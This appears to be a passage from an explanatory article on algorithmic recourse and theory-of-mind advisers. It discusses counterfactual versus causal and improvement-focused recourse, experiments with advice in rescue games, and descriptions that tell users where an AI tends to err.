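Asking players directly may work as well as using a network. If each question loses 1 point and players answer truthfully, asking all 100 and explaining the beep to the 10 who don't know gains 200 − 40 − 100 = 60 points, the same as using the score in the table.

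The gain also needs measuring, and uncertainty about it can matter more than uncertainty about the player. In the experiment, knowing the signal was worth about 32 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 58. If a message during a mission had the same effect and still carried a 4-point penalty, the threshold for p could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.8. A concept score could help if players with higher scores gained more from the message. But a score of 0.9 instead of 0.6 does not by itself mean a larger gain, because the score measures something in the network.

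### Advice on how to obtain a different decision

Researchers have had a similar debate about *algorithmic recourse*, which is advice on how to obtain a different decision from an automated system, such as a loan after a refusal. Such advice can come from a counterfactual explanation that shows the smallest change to a person's data that would alter the decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this kind of explanation describes the situation the person needs to be in but not how to reach it.

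In one example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would list a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 as changes that would secure the loan. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to their savings. This increases the total by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000, which is enough for the loan, so the $25,000 raise in the explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary.

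Advice taken from a counterfactual can also fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers whose model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude. But if the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the field uphill also makes it colder, and the predicted harvest may not improve.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how the necessary change depends on such side effects. A bank lends if income exceeds spending by 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. Raising income by 0.5 seems sufficient. If the applicant spends a share α of any extra income, however, the necessary raise is

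0.5 / (1 − α).

For α = 0.5 this is a whole unit, and if the applicant spends all the extra income, no raise is enough.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is generally certain to produce the new decision only if those changes affect none of the person's other data. They therefore search for actions instead of changes in the data. Their method looks for the set of actions A that minimises

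cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where h is the decision model, x is the person's present data and x_A is the data after the actions and all their consequences.

An activation edit has the same limitation as a counterfactual explanation, because it changes the activations along only one direction. A player who learns what the beep means may take a different route and see different rooms, which changes much of the map the network receives. The edit therefore may not correctly predict the network's next output, let alone the player's next move.

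### Changing the prediction or changing the situation

Advice that accounts for all these consequences can still have the wrong aim. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable decision by the model, from *improvement*, a favourable change in the outcome the model is meant to predict.

In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to predict whether visitors without a recent test have Covid. The prediction depends partly on whether the visitor has a cough, so a visitor with a cough might change it by taking cough drops. This would not affect the infection, because the cough is only a symptom. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the risk of infection.

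Their method, ICR, recommends the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 after a, given the person's data) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 is the desired state, such as being free of infection, and γ is the confidence that the person wants. Since suppressing symptoms cannot make Y more likely, the method recommends only actions on causes of Y.

Improvement usually leads to acceptance as well if the model predicts accurately after the action. If its average prediction then equals γ and it accepts people above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance is at least

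(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.9.

König and colleagues compared ICR with counterfactual explanations and with Karimi and colleagues' causal method on four simulated datasets. In the three where people could change a sign of the desired state without changing the state itself, the two older methods produced almost no improvement in that state. The older methods advised simulated applicants for a programming job only to change their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, while ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

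The older methods recommended easier changes, since editing a profile takes less effort than earning a degree. But when König and colleagues trained other models on the same data to a similar accuracy, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice. They accepted people who had followed ICR almost as often as the original model had. The simulations gave ICR the correct causal model, so they show how well it can work with that knowledge, but not how often anyone has it.

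People may also need explanations for purposes other than improvement. König and colleagues accept that fooling a model may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. They also point out that some people want to contest a decision. If a model predicts a high Covid risk because of someone's country of origin, that person benefits from learning that a different country would have lowered the predicted risk, even though they can't change where they come from. An explanation used to contest a decision has to describe the model accurately. A concept score can do this and still be poor grounds for advice, which has to be accurate about the world.

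In the rescue game, the network predicts where the player will go, but the adviser sends a message to raise the score. The message could make the player enter a room, as an edited model predicted, and the player could still lose points because another room contained more victims.

### How much causal knowledge advice requires

Plečko and colleagues object that some causal methods need equations for how every relevant fact about a person arises, which is unrealistic in most applications. They also object that earlier methods treat a second attempt as a repeat of the first with only the recommended action changed.

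They give the example of a student who fails an exam without having attended the teaching assistants' office hours, then attends them and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is probably much the same, but sleep and stress may be different, so the second result depends on more than the office hours. Their methods let such hidden circumstances carry over partly from one attempt to the next. Given data on the same people before and after they acted, the methods can estimate how strongly the two attempts are related.

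Conditions also change before a rescue player acts on a message. By the next double beep, the player has less time left and has seen more of the building, so a calculation about the door just passed may no longer apply.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, consider an employer whose model favours applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub. If many rejected applicants use tools that generate activity automatically, activity will no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model will reflect this and reject some of the people who followed the advice. A master's degree, however, is likely to keep its value because studying for it teaches the applicant something.

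They prove that advice can invalidate itself in this way if it changes effects of the desired state, or if such effects influence which action a person takes. In their simulations, counterfactual explanations and acceptance-focused causal advice often became invalid, while ICR stayed valid in a wide range of settings. They therefore recommend advising people to act only on causes of that state.

A similar problem could affect a concept direction for not knowing the signal. Once an adviser has explained the beep to many players, those who pass a room after two beeps will more often be short of time or have already searched the room. A direction learned from earlier recordings could then give these informed players high scores for not knowing the signal.

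*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) includes these effects of advice on later data when it trains a decision model, but it still assumes the causal relationships are known and leaves uncertainty about them to future work.

The randomised trial proposed earlier for the rescue game needs much less. It can estimate a message's average effect, though not its effect on each individual, even if no one knows how knowledge, routes and scores influence one another.

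### Advice timed by a model of the rescuer's mind

The users who corrected concept bottleneck models in the studies described earlier were trying to improve a model's output. Far fewer experiments concern the situation in the beep proposal, where a system models a person in order to decide what to tell them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, tested a system of this kind, although it did not use directions in a latent space. (*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what someone else believes or wants.)

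Their participants played a game in which a rescue team had to defuse 12 bombs in a limited time. For each bomb, the participant decided whether to defuse it alone or call for help. The hardest bombs required help, but teammates took longer to arrive the farther away they were.

One part of the system, a program trained by rewards, recommended the best choice. The other part, a *Bayesian network* (a diagram of variables connected by probabilities), learned from each participant's earlier choices how that person responded to the type of bomb, the distance and the remaining time. When the network confidently predicted that the participant would choose differently from the program, a message recommended the better choice and gave a reason.

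To find the reason, the system changed one feature of the situation at a time and counted how many steps it took for the program's recommendation to change. The fewer steps it took, the more important the feature was. The system then looked for an important feature that the participant seemed to be ignoring. For example, a message might say that calling for help would take too much time.

Li and colleagues recruited 247 people online, kept the data from 214 and assigned participants at random to four groups:

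| Group | Advice |
|---|---|
| Full system | Recommended choice when the network predicted a mistake, with a reason the person seemed to overlook |
| Program only | Recommended choice at random times, with the program's most important reason |
| Tips | General tips based on the person's previous choice |
| Control | None |

Each person played three practice missions and nine that counted. The group with the full system performed significantly better than each of the other three (p < 0.05). The program-only group received advice about equally often, in 9.5% of rounds, so the number of messages does not explain the difference. But the advice to the two groups differed in both its timing and the reasons it gave, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

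Participants followed the immediate recommendation 86.9% of the time with the full system and 90.1% of the time with the program alone. People's willingness to follow advice is therefore little evidence that the system represents them accurately.

Li and colleagues also examined whether people used the reason in later choices. By their measure, people did so after 48.1% of messages from the full system, compared with 22.7% from the program alone. The measure may favour the full system, because it counts a success when a new connection appears in the Bayesian network's model of the participant, and the full system selected reasons that were missing from that model. A message giving a reason the participant already used could hardly produce a new connection.

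The experiment is good evidence that advice can help when a model of the person selects its timing and content, but it does not test whether an explanation of that model helps. The reasons in the messages came from the program that recommended choices and from gaps in the participant's behaviour. The beep proposal would require computing which concept had been most important in predicting the participant's next choice, and nobody did this.

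### Finding the teammate who is mistaken

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* concerns an earlier step, finding the person who needs correcting. Two players had a list in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third player's list swapped these meanings. The model's inputs were the victims that came into each player's view and the markers the player then placed. The model was a Bayesian network with a named variable for each player's list, so it did not need to find a concept in a latent space.

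In 52 test missions, the model identified the player with the different list 65% of the time, against 33% for guessing. In another 12 missions, which human observers also judged, the model was right 41% of the time and the observers 33%. The model got about one more mission right than guessing would, so the second test provides little evidence about whether the model is better than people.

Many of the model's errors occurred when players hardly used the markers or invented their own meaning for them. One player used the number 2 for rooms full of rubble, and the model would treat such markers as a sign of the other list. So a person can act as though they hold a particular false belief when they have a different purpose.

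The study did not test whether correcting the mistaken player would help, and an adviser might not need to identify that player. Telling all three players that their lists differ would solve the problem, whoever had the unusual one. Identifying the player would be worthwhile only if there were a good reason not to interrupt the other two, or if the adviser did not know that anyone had a different list. The model already had that information. The researchers acknowledge that in real life an adviser may have to work out what kind of misunderstanding there is.

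### Advisers that comment on what players think

DARPA's programme on artificial social intelligence also tested software that gave advice. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) analysed messages that six software advisers sent to teams of rescuers, each made up of a medic, a transporter and an engineer. The advisers could follow the players' actions but did not know where the victims were.

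Williams and colleagues sorted the messages by content. About 30% were encouragement, such as praise for rescuing victims. About 14% mainly stated what a player seemed to need, intend or misunderstand, for instance that one player appeared to need help with a critical victim.

Teams that received more messages of this second kind scored lower in their second mission (r = −0.286) and rescued fewer critical victims (r = −0.242). Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have interfered with the players' understanding of one another or repeated what they already knew.

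However, poor performance could have produced the messages rather than the other way round, because a team in difficulty gives an adviser more occasions to remark that somebody needs help. When Williams and colleagues used the percentage of a mission's messages that were of this kind, rather than the number, the correlation with the score was close to zero (−0.076). The correlation of −0.286 would account for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The result is a reason to test such messages before using them, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

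Williams and colleagues refer readers to other publications for the advisers' internal designs, and they analyze all six advisers together. Their results therefore do not show whether an adviser that reads concepts from a latent space does better or worse than one that does not.

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the programme's tasks, arguing that players could do very well in them without much social interaction. The advisers' ability to infer mental states could therefore contribute little, although the advisers were still useful in other ways. A poor result for comments about mental states might thus be due more to the tasks than to a flaw in the idea.

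Gurney proposes that software should reason about what people think only when the situation calls for it. His model requires, among other things, that people have different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer about what they think. The beep experiment meets this requirement, so his objection has less force there. A related objection remains, because an adviser can do well without working out what any individual knows if nearly everyone is ignorant of the signal and explaining it takes little effort.

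### Telling people when an AI tends to be wrong

Sometimes the person who needs information is the model's user. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of cases. Unlike an explanation of a single prediction, these descriptions report past performance without giving reasons, and they require neither concepts nor access to the model's activations.

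They recruited 225 participants for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and a warning about the kinds of cases the AI often got wrong. They had prepared the AI's answers in advance. These were right for 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but for only 2 of 5 in one difficult set and 1 of 5 in the other.

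People who had both the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews (95% interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and identifying birds (0 to 16 points). Accuracy did not differ significantly for satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly in any of the tasks between people who saw the warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers.

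The warnings did help with one pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without an AI, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. The warnings did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the hotel reviews that carried them. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a participant who always reversed the AI's answer would have been right on 4 of 5 reviews in one difficult group and 3 of 5 in the other. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.
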